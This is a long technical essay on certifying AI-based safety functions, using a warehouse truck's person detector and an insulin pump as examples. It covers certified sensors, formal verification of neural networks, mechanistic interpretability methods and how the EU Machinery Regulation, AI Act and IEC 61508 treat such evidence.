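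Makers can buy the sensor already certified. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a SICK scanner that stops a machine when it detects a person in the hazard zone, and suggests driverless transport vehicles as one application. But the scanner's certificate doesn't cover the truck's brakes or the floor it drives on. If a wet floor reduced the braking rate to 0.7 metres per second squared, the truck in the example would need about 3.7 metres to stop from full speed. If braking started 3 metres from the person, the truck would hit them at nearly 1 metre per second. A conventional monitor can also contain systematic mistakes, but engineers have established ways to look for them.

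### When a monitor is not enough

A monitor protects people only from hazards that its sensor can detect. The truck's scanner, for example, may miss a worker who leans into the aisle above its beam. According to the European Commission's minutes of April 2025, a representative of the European Trade Union Institute said that workers sometimes had to wear special "detectable" clothing or lanyard connectors so that sensors would pick them up. These measures work for trained staff but do not protect visitors who have not been given them.

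The machine also needs a safe state to enter. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses its authorisation to act. A stopped truck may still be unsafe if it is on a ramp or blocks a fire exit.

The insulin pump has no equivalent of the brake, because insulin that is already under the skin goes on lowering glucose for hours after the pump stops. A monitor therefore has to intervene before the reading becomes dangerous. One simple rule would allow a dose *u* only if

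*G* − *S*(*I* + *u*) ≥ 70,

where *G* is the current glucose level in mg/dL, *I* is the insulin that has not acted yet, and *S* is the fall in glucose that each unit causes. With invented values of *G* = 150, *S* = 50 and *I* = 1, the largest permitted dose is 0.6 units. The insulin still waiting to act is like the truck's braking distance, because the controller can no longer take it back.

Unlike the truck's braking rate, *S* varies from person to person and from hour to hour. If exercise had raised it to 80, the same dose would bring glucose down to 22, which is life-threatening. Stopping the pump for too long is also dangerous because it can lead to ketoacidosis. The fallback could deliver the patient's usual background rate, but even that may be too much after exercise. The safe region for a pump therefore has an upper and a lower limit, and both depend on a model of the patient. This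 gives the FDA good reason to ask for clinical data even when a pump has dose caps and a cut-off.

False stops are the third difficulty, and for machinery they may matter most commercially. A laser scanner reacts to a stray pallet just as it does to a person. If a truck makes 15 unnecessary stops an hour and loses 12 seconds to each, it loses 5% of its working time, and a fleet of 20 loses the work of one truck. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) says that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, and calls AI perception a promising solution. Makers therefore have a reason to put the network back inside the safety function.

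### Products with a network inside the safety function

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes a design of this kind for autonomous forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, a forklift's sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, which makes the forklift slow to a crawl or stop. NVIDIA's design adds fixed cameras around the loading area and an AI system that tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the AI detects nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. It reactivates them when a worker enters the area.

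The AI has two conventional safeguards. One is a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, and restores the onboard functions if it detects any of these. The other is a separate program with fixed states and rules that controls when those functions are muted. It runs on an isolated part of the processor that NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3.

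The SIL 3 claim covers that hardware, not the network. The decision program can follow its rules correctly and still mute the onboard sensors because the network has missed a worker in a clear, ordinary image. The input monitor would not react, because it checks whether the images are suitable, not whether the network's answer is right. The warehouse truck's scanner stays on when the network makes a mistake, but here the mistake switches off the sensors that might have detected the worker, so the network is part of the safety function.

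According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer-loading design as a safety concept, a step that comes before certifying a finished product. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how other companies integrate its platform. Those companies then take NVIDIA's inspection certificate to an outside certifier. Agility is using the laboratory before final third-party certification of the safety software and AI components in its humanoid robot, Digit. The outside certifier's judgement should carry more weight than NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in its platform.

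Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) says the Czech firm's camera sensor, NeuraSafe, has been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it stops the machine or prevents it from starting. The regional website Brno Region says the company's sensor contains a computing unit with a neural network that analyses the scene in real time. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier and describes an orange zone where a robot slows down and a red zone where it stops.

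The certificate is an important precedent if it covers the trained network, but in its announcement Invanta doesn't say whether the assessor examined the network itself or mainly the hardware and self-tests around it. Invanta gives the standard and the level there, but no failure rate, test data or conditions of use, and doesn't mention a conventional second channel. SIL 1 is below the truck's SIL 2 target, so the sensor could not replace the truck's scanner on its own.

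Testing is most realistic at SIL 1, which needs only about 300,000 failure-free hours. Technický týdeník reports that Invanta had sold more than 70 units of its earlier sensor, NeuraSmart. Seventy sensors running day and night would complete those hours in about six months, if someone recorded every person they missed. None of the published accounts says that Invanta used such a record.

Other certificates are based on test principles rather than a SIL. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* reports that the German accident insurer for the construction industry certified an AI camera in March 2025 under two sets of test principles, GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. The announcement gives no SIL or PL, and it refers to AI-supported assistance systems, which suggests that a driver remains responsible for stopping. DGUV Test has since published a newer version of GS-Bau-71, *Principles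 for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026). LUIS Technology also advertises a "safe AI camera", in which a conventional safety controller monitors the video signal and the AI. The company calls its architecture "certifiable", which is a claim that it could be certified in future.

The certificate that Sonair (2026) publishes for its ADAR ultrasonic sensor includes details that Invanta's announcement leaves out. It rates the sensor as SIL 2 capable and PL d. It also lists failure rates, confirms that the manufacturer's design process met the SIL 2 requirements, and forbids use in a function that requires a higher level. The sensor's task is to detect people or objects above a set size, and the certificate mentions no neural network. An engineer can check a size limit with a test object, but there is no equivalent test object for the category "person".

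### What a solver can prove about a network

Formal verification offers direct evidence about the weights. A developer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a solver program tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. The solver finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. Formal verification is also one of the few static methods, in the sense of IEC 61508, that developers can apply to weights.

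For example, a tiny network might take an input *x* between −1 and 1, have two internal units, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and output *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The developer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The solver first calculates bounds for each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, which only proves that *y* is at most 2. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* ≥ 0, *h*₂ is zero, and if *x* ≤ 0, *h*₁ is zero. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the condition.

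Each unit that can be on or off may require another split, which can double the number of cases. Practical solvers avoid checking most cases individually by calculating tighter bounds, which often settle many cases at once.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the Reluplex solver and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network should advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the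 2026 competition, each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and the leading solvers settled many of them in about two seconds.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

The competition compared thirteen solvers on the same problems. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding either a proof or a valid counterexample for each. The table shows its results on several groups of problems.

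| Network and property | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier with 138 million parameters, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 18 |
| Simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 |
| Two small vision transformers with up to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with many hard cases chosen deliberately | 60 | 38 |
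| Controller for a simulated quadrotor, 275 parameters | 80 | 80 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the type of network and the size of the input set also matter. The winner settled every problem for the largest classifier, but only about three-fifths of the problems for transformers that were well over a thousand times smaller. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The organisers accepted them, but Ladner and colleagues caution that these problems might not be enough to detect an unsound solver, because the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples.

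Provable networks also tend to be inaccurate. One classifier in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 84% of them right, but it is provably right on only 66% when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, gets 57% of the unaltered photographs right and is provably right on 35% under those changes. These classifiers do a different task from the truck's detector, but the truck's SIL 2 target allows far less error.

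Solvers also produce wrong results. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 incorrect results or invalid counterexamples, and the winner for one. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the software used. A maker would have to prove each property with a margin larger than the rounding error on the truck's own processor.

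Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it received no penalties in the main track. An assessor might still hesitate to rely on a large program that few people have reviewed. The organisers eventually want solvers to produce proofs that another program can check. The assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much smaller than the solver. Simplex similarly uses a simple monitor to check a complicated controller.

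### Does the proof cover people?

For the truck, the specification is still the harder problem, because nobody can write down what a person looks like. A developer can instead take a photograph of a worker and use the solver to try to prove that the detector still finds the worker after any small change to the pixels. With 300,000 labelled photographs, that would give 300,000 proofs, each covering only small changes to one photograph. When a worker turns round or crouches, the image changes far more than these proofs cover.

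Proofs about camera movement can be limited to very small movements. One group of 100 competition problems concerned robots that recognise objects indoors, with camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A truck travelling at 2 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in five millionths of a second. The winner settled 99 of the problems.

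Researchers have tried to describe larger sets of images with a second network that generates them. In one example, the solver analyses an image generator together with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This lets the solver cover a range of positions at once. The winning solver settled all 60 problems of this kind. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce. If a generator for the truck never produced a crouching worker in dim light, a proof could succeed even if the detector missed every such worker. The maker would still have to show that the generator covers the people in a real warehouse, which is the original specification problem.

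Formal verification suits the insulin pump better because its controller has a few measured inputs with clear meanings. The maker could use a solver to prove that the network never recommends insulin when glucose is below 70 and falling, or that a higher reading never leads to a smaller dose, all else being equal. The competition included similar properties for networks that manage computer systems, where a larger input had to produce a larger output. Its new specification format can also describe several networks at once, so a maker could look for the largest difference between an old dosing network and its retrained replacement.

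Solvers can also prove properties of a controller and the system it controls together. The quadrotor problems in the table are about whether the controller keeps the aircraft stable, and a small network models the aircraft's physics. A similar proof for the pump would need a model of the patient. The proof would hold for the modelled patient, and the maker would still need clinical data to show how closely real patients resemble the model.

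## What can mechanistic interpretability show about a controller today?

A solver needs a written condition to prove, and it is hard to write one for the warehouse truck's person detector. Mechanistic interpretability instead starts from the trained network's internal computations. Researchers might discover, for example, that the detector responds mostly to yellow vests. The maker could then correct this before the truck encounters a visitor in a dark jacket.

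Mechanistic interpretability works with activations, the numbers a network's internal units compute between input and output. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly and change one during a run to see what happens. Interpreting the numbers is much harder than measuring them, because they come without labels.

### Explanations from outside the network

Many better-known explanations don't describe the network's internal computation. A saliency map covers only one image, highlighting the pixels that most influenced the output. For the truck, it might highlight a worker's vest, but the highlight would look the same whether the network responded to the vest's colour, its shape or the outline of the person wearing it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decided against saliency maps in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because the maps can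 depend on subjective interpretation.

When a controller has few inputs, engineers can vary them and plot the response. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a learned controller of factory air compressors. The researchers held the pressure fixed and varied the forecast demand. In the simplest configuration, the response changed smoothly and always in the same direction. This is a good check for gross errors, but it is a form of testing and covers only the plotted states. An insulin controller that uses the last hour of glucose readings has 12 inputs from the sensor alone, and trying every combination of ten values for each would take a trillion runs.

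A controller can also produce its own explanation. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a design in which a language model gives an insulin dose and a written reason for it. Sarkar does not treat the reason as evidence of safety, and a conventional program checks every dose before the pump delivers it. This check is the right precaution because the written reason may not describe the computation that produced the dose.

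Some learned controllers are simple enough to read directly. In *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learned part multiplies measures of recent high and low glucose by trained coefficients to decide how much to change a patient's insulin settings. An engineer can inspect each coefficient and ask a doctor whether it makes sense. The methods below are for networks too large to inspect this way.

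### Probes and causal interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ a list of trained weights. For the truck, a researcher could label images as "crouching" or "standing", train a probe on one layer of the detector, and test it on new images. High accuracy would show that the layer contains this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A second probe, trained on the raw image, would help to show whether the detector or the probe had done the work.

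But the network may not use the information that a probe finds. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained probes on robot models that receive written instructions. The probes identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, yet the robots' behaviour depended little on the instruction when the scene made the task obvious. When the researchers told one model not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A truck maker that found "crouching" with a probe therefore could not conclude that the brake responds to it.

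To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an aisle with and without a worker, and record the activations for both. They then run the network on the empty aisle again, but copy in the activations from the other run at one chosen place. The effect is

*M*(with the copied activations) − *M*(without them),

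where *M* is a measure of the output. If the detector's score for "person" jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, the chosen place carries information that matters to the decision, at least for this pair of images.

The result is harder to interpret when a change has no effect. Other parts of the network can compensate for the change, so a component that seems irrelevant in the experiment may still matter in normal use. The copied activations can also put the network into a state that no real image would produce.

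Patching takes a separate run for every place in the network, so researchers often use attribution patching, an approximation that needs less computation. It multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations by the gradient of *M*, which indicates how *M* responds to very small changes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the approximation with real patching in two robot models. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. When they reversed directions in π0.5's instructions, such as "left" to "right", the approximation gave an effect near zero at several layers where real patching found a strong negative one, and the approximate results alone would not have revealed the error.

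### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

In circuit analysis, researchers trace how the parts of a network feed into one another and try to describe the algorithm those parts carry out. A description based on interventions holds for the inputs the researchers tried. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that one derived from the weights applies to all inputs. A successful circuit analysis therefore supports a much stronger claim than a probe does. It can still mislead if it covers the main route through the network but omits a minor one that decides rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

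Circuits are easiest to find when each unit has one meaning, but most units don't. A network usually represents more quantities than it has units, so each unit responds to a mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixture. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few "features":

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *α*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

Each *u*ᵢ is a fixed direction, each *α*ᵢ measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

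‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *α*ᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second keeps most features at zero, and a larger *λ* leaves fewer active. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature, give it a name such as "gripper closing", and may fix the feature at a high value to see whether the robot closes its gripper.

A named feature supports the claim that a direction in the activations is associated with a concept. If holding the feature at a set value changes the behaviour as expected, that direction can also affect what the network does. Neither result shows that the set of features is complete. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the robot model π0.5, after averaging them over the 50 positions that represent the coming movement. The autoencoders reproduced over 95% of the variation, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed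 ones cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

### How a network plans its moves

The most complete account of a network that chooses actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planning program. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that matches the board. It runs through the layers three times before each move.

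The researchers guessed that, for every square, the network might represent the direction from which the player will next enter and the direction in which a box will next leave. Linear probes with only 160 parameters decoded both directions far better than probes on the raw board did. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the researchers made the player wait for five steps before moving.

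They then tried to change the network's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and added the probes' directions to the activations so that the network would treat the short route as unused. The player took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. In another 200 levels, where the choice was between routes for a box, the rates were 56% to 81% with the probes' directions and 4% to 32% with random ones. Results varied widely between random directions, so a comparison with only one would have been poor evidence.

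Taufeeque and colleagues went further with another network of the same design, whose final layers alone have about 800,000 parameters. They found that they could read the plan without probes, because 59 of the 96 channels directly hold planned paths. They also found out from the weights how the network builds a path:

1. It marks a first step next to each box and each target.
2. Small patterns of weights extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
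3. When a path meets a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets another path grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested this account by altering the network. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

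The analysis also found that the network doesn't represent path length in its plans, even though training penalised every step. Ordinary tests would probably miss this. The network usually takes the shorter path because a shorter path connects sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. A controller that follows the intended rule only as a side effect may stop doing so when conditions change.

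Even here the explanation is incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The game is also far simpler than a warehouse, since its board is small and the network sees all of it.

### Robots that take written instructions

Recent work on robots concentrates on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build them from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for units associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" in the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA. They fixed 10 or 20 of these units at a high value while a simulated robot did ten household tasks. The arm moved on average 27.73% further with the "fast" units fixed than with the "slow" ones.

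The result shows that some of the language model's concepts still influence movement. The method is a weak safety measure because it shifts an average, whereas a conventional speed cap sets a limit. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a feedback controller that keeps adjusting such units during the task. The interpretability tool then becomes part of the product, so the maker has to test it too.

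Grant and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than 420,000 trials of six models ranging from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. They recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the same model while it processed a different scene and instruction. The 3-billion-parameter π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

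The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. With copied activations, the model switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. It never switched in 49 trials without copied activations, and it switched once in 48 trials with random changes of the same size. The researchers then moved the target object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the copied activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

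Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why they fail when somebody moves an object slightly. Their experiment only partly supports this. They copied activations over those in the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's movements, where the command must be nearly finished, so this was close to replaying a recording. Without the copied activations, the arm did find the moved object. A benchmark they cite is better evidence for their conclusion. In it, π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of attempts after small changes of position.

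Wulff and Cangelosi found similar evidence about language when they altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments in simulated tasks. Reversing directions or leaving the instruction empty strongly affected both models' predictions, but naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. Because they compared each predicted movement with the original demonstration, they could show that the words influenced the predicted movement, but not that the robot interpreted them correctly.

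The most useful result for a safety engineer may be the diagnostic monitor that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built from sparse features in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature fired, and tested the names on new runs. In OpenVLA, holding a single named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in 92% to 100% of steps for 12 of 14 movement concepts, up from at most 25% before. Random features held at the same strength did not steer the arm.

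Their monitor raises an alarm when the features depart from their pattern in successful runs. On π0.5, it had a 0.991 chance of scoring a random failed attempt as more suspicious than a random successful one. A monitor that used all the activations, without named features, reached 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms. Detection improved only slightly, and the main gain is the explanation. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model got the bowl's position wrong or moved on to closing too early. The monitor can report that the feature for "closing next" was active while the one for "near the bowl" was not.

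The alarm's score is a weighted sum, so it divides exactly into contributions from each feature. These contributions show exactly why the alarm went off, but they don't necessarily explain the failure, because the weights come from associations in past runs. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly sorts features by whether they are associated more with failed or successful runs. In the truck's case, accident investigators could still learn more from a log of such features than from a log of the detector's outputs.

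### Would random features do as well?

A name that seems to fit a feature is weak evidence, because people are good at finding patterns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by building autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the pattern of activity stayed random, then scoring them on three common tests.

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
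|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the network's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A good score on these tests can't establish that trained features are meaningful, because a partly random set scores almost as well. The small differences don't prove that the trained features are meaningless, however. Korznikov and colleagues place their result among a growing number of disappointing results from practical tasks.

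According to Ahmed and colleagues, Aiden Swann and others found in 2026 that most sparse features in two robot models were memorised, meaning they fired only in a narrow set of scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. A feature that means "gripper near the bowl" in one kitchen and nothing elsewhere would be little use in a safety argument.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the earlier study's method was at fault. It averaged the activations for each camera frame, and a person named each feature after looking at the runs where it fired. When Ahmed and colleagues kept the positions separate and tested every name on unseen runs, they found many general features, but none among single units or random directions in the same model. This is the best answer so far for robots, and Grant and colleagues' experience with averaging in π0.5 supports it.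 It doesn't fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because outperforming a random direction is easier than outperforming an autoencoder that is only partly random.

Interventions also have a statistical limit. Suppose the truck's maker finds a feature for yellow vests, removes it on 3,000 test images, and sees that the detector still finds every worker. By the rule of three, the maker can be 95% confident only that the detector needs the feature in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such images. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations they tried, probably because several features carry the same concept. So the detector might still rely on the vests through another feature.

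### From an explanation to a guarantee

Two careful teams can also explain the same network differently. In 2023 and 2024, researchers studied small networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. One team concluded that the networks computed with the matrices that mathematicians use to represent rearrangements. The other concluded that they sorted the rearrangements into subsets called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had experiments to support their view, but they found a structure that both had overlooked.

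Wu and colleagues judged the explanations with the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method assumes that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove how well it performs with less work than trying every input. A program uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is low but still valid.

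Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with one layer and about 8,300 parameters. They found that a trained network gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates the output.

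A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but the explanation makes a shorter proof possible. The researchers showed that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for the remainder.

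| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's main parts and the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third relies almost entirely on the explanation and can no longer establish that the networks are accurate, although their accuracy hasn't changed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this trade-off to grade any explanation, since a better one should allow a tighter guarantee for the same work.

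The main obstacle to larger networks is that small errors compound. Suppose each layer can multiply an existing error by up to *K* and adds a new one of up to *δ*. After layer *l*, the worst possible error is

*ε*ₗ = *Kε*ₗ₋₁ + *δ*.

With invented values of *K* = 3 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer and about 295 after ten, which makes the guarantee worthless. In practice most of the errors might cancel, but nobody can assume this in a proof without explaining why it happens.

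Wu and colleagues used their own explanation of the rearrangement networks to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 inputs. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee on their own, which shows that both were at least incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a type of layer that Gross and colleagues' networks lacked, again on a small arithmetic task.

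Until recently, researchers had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could generate proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers. The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They obtained useful limits within individual layers, but the errors were too large for any useful guarantee about the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same unit. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's share of a unit's activity from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

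One difficulty is that OpenVLA is about 200 times larger than that language model. Another is that the guarantees cover average accuracy over a known set of inputs. Even the 95.3% proof leaves room for an error on one input in 21, far more than the truck's SIL 2 target allows. A compact proof, like a solver, also needs a rule for the right answer. An insulin network trained to imitate a conventional dosing algorithm has one, because the algorithm gives the correct dose for every input. Such a network could also be small, so the pump is a more promising place than the truck to try a compact proof.

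## Could mechanistic interpretability count toward certification?

Suppose the warehouse truck's maker has studied the weights of its person detector and can explain some of the detector's decisions. An assessor could count the explanation as evidence of safety only if the rules allow such evidence and the assessor has good reason to believe the explanation.

### What the rules ask about a controller's inner workings

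Words such as "transparency" and "explainability" cover several kinds of information. A warehouse worker may want to know that the truck is about to turn left. An accident investigator may want to know why the detector gave one image a low score. An assessor may want evidence that a computation inside the network, such as a response to yellow vests, controls the output across a range of images. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide this third kind of information, but most of the rules are about informing users or explaining single outputs.

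The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a machine to explain its actions. Where relevant, makers must design a self-evolving machine with varying levels of autonomy to tell operators, in a comprehensible way, "what it is going to do and why". This requirement is in the ergonomics section of Annex III, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The truck could comply by projecting an arrow on the floor and displaying "turning left, aisle 4 blocked". An ordinary program could produce that message from the route plan without analysing the network. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the requirement doesn't apply to a frozen controller.

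The AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems mainly serve the organisation that uses the system. Article 13 requires enough transparency for that organisation to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and stop it. A maker could meet much of this with good instructions, a clear display and a stop button. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but this applies to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not to safety components of products.

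An assessor can examine more of the insulin pump's controller. The AI Act requires documentation of the algorithm's general logic and main design choices. A notified body may also ask for the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. Neither provision requires anyone to work out what the parameters do. According to the preamble of the EU's AI Omnibus, the Commission may limit individual AI Act duties where product law, such as medical device law, already gives equivalent protection. Articles 13 and 14 will affect the truck only once the Commission has reflected them in its delegated acts.

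In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, or how it reached a result. The principles are not binding, and "when available" means that a maker with no logic to communicate can still follow them.

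TR 5469, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, goes further and treats explanation as possible evidence of safety. It suggests checking whether an explanation is understandable to its intended recipient, correct, complete, reproducible, and adequate for the confidence required. Where a full explanation isn't possible, it still suggests a methodical, documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is, taking the risk into account. It also expects that sufficiently explainable AI, if anyone achieves it, would let developers assure learned algorithms in much the same way as conventional software.

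They also warn that an account of a network's middle layers cannot justify safe behaviour on its own, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it. The truck's detector, for example, might represent a crouching worker accurately in its middle layers and then lose that information before the output.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), which presented the scheme during its development, listed interpretability and explainability as separate desirable properties, alongside verifiability and robustness. The intended users of ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, include regulators and auditors who have to judge whether an explanation is sufficient. None of these laws and documents requires or forbids a maker to submit evidence about a mechanism.

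### Where the evidence could enter

Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets the required results, but the maker chooses how to demonstrate them. A truck maker could therefore include an analysis of the controller's weights in its technical file.

IEC 61508 prescribes methods, but developers may also use techniques that its tables don't list, according to *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a support page from Omron, which makes industrial controls. Developers must choose techniques appropriate to the safety integrity level (SIL). They should consider their experience with a technique, the size and complexity of the application, and recognised good practice in the industry. There is little evidence that interpretability is recognised good practice, because few machinery makers have used it for this purpose.

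The 61508 Association's guidance for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), also allows alternative techniques that meet the spirit of the standard, provided the assessor finds them appropriate for the requirement and the SIL. It reproduces an informal scale of rigour from IEC 61508-3.

| Rigour | What the method offers | Examples | Suggested minimum for |
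|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No objective acceptance criteria, or limited ones | Black-box testing based on judgement, field trials | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Tests or analysis with coverage measures | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof | SIL 4, as the highest rigour available |

Most current interpretability results would rank as R1, because a researcher looks at what activates a feature and judges that a name fits. An experiment with a pass mark fixed in advance might reach R2, and a compact proof would reach R3 if anyone could produce one for a network of useful size. The truck's braking function needs SIL 2, for which the suggested minimum is R1, so a lack of rigour alone would not exclude interpretability. But a rating on this scale covers only what one method contributes to one property,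 and a developer needs to combine many methods.

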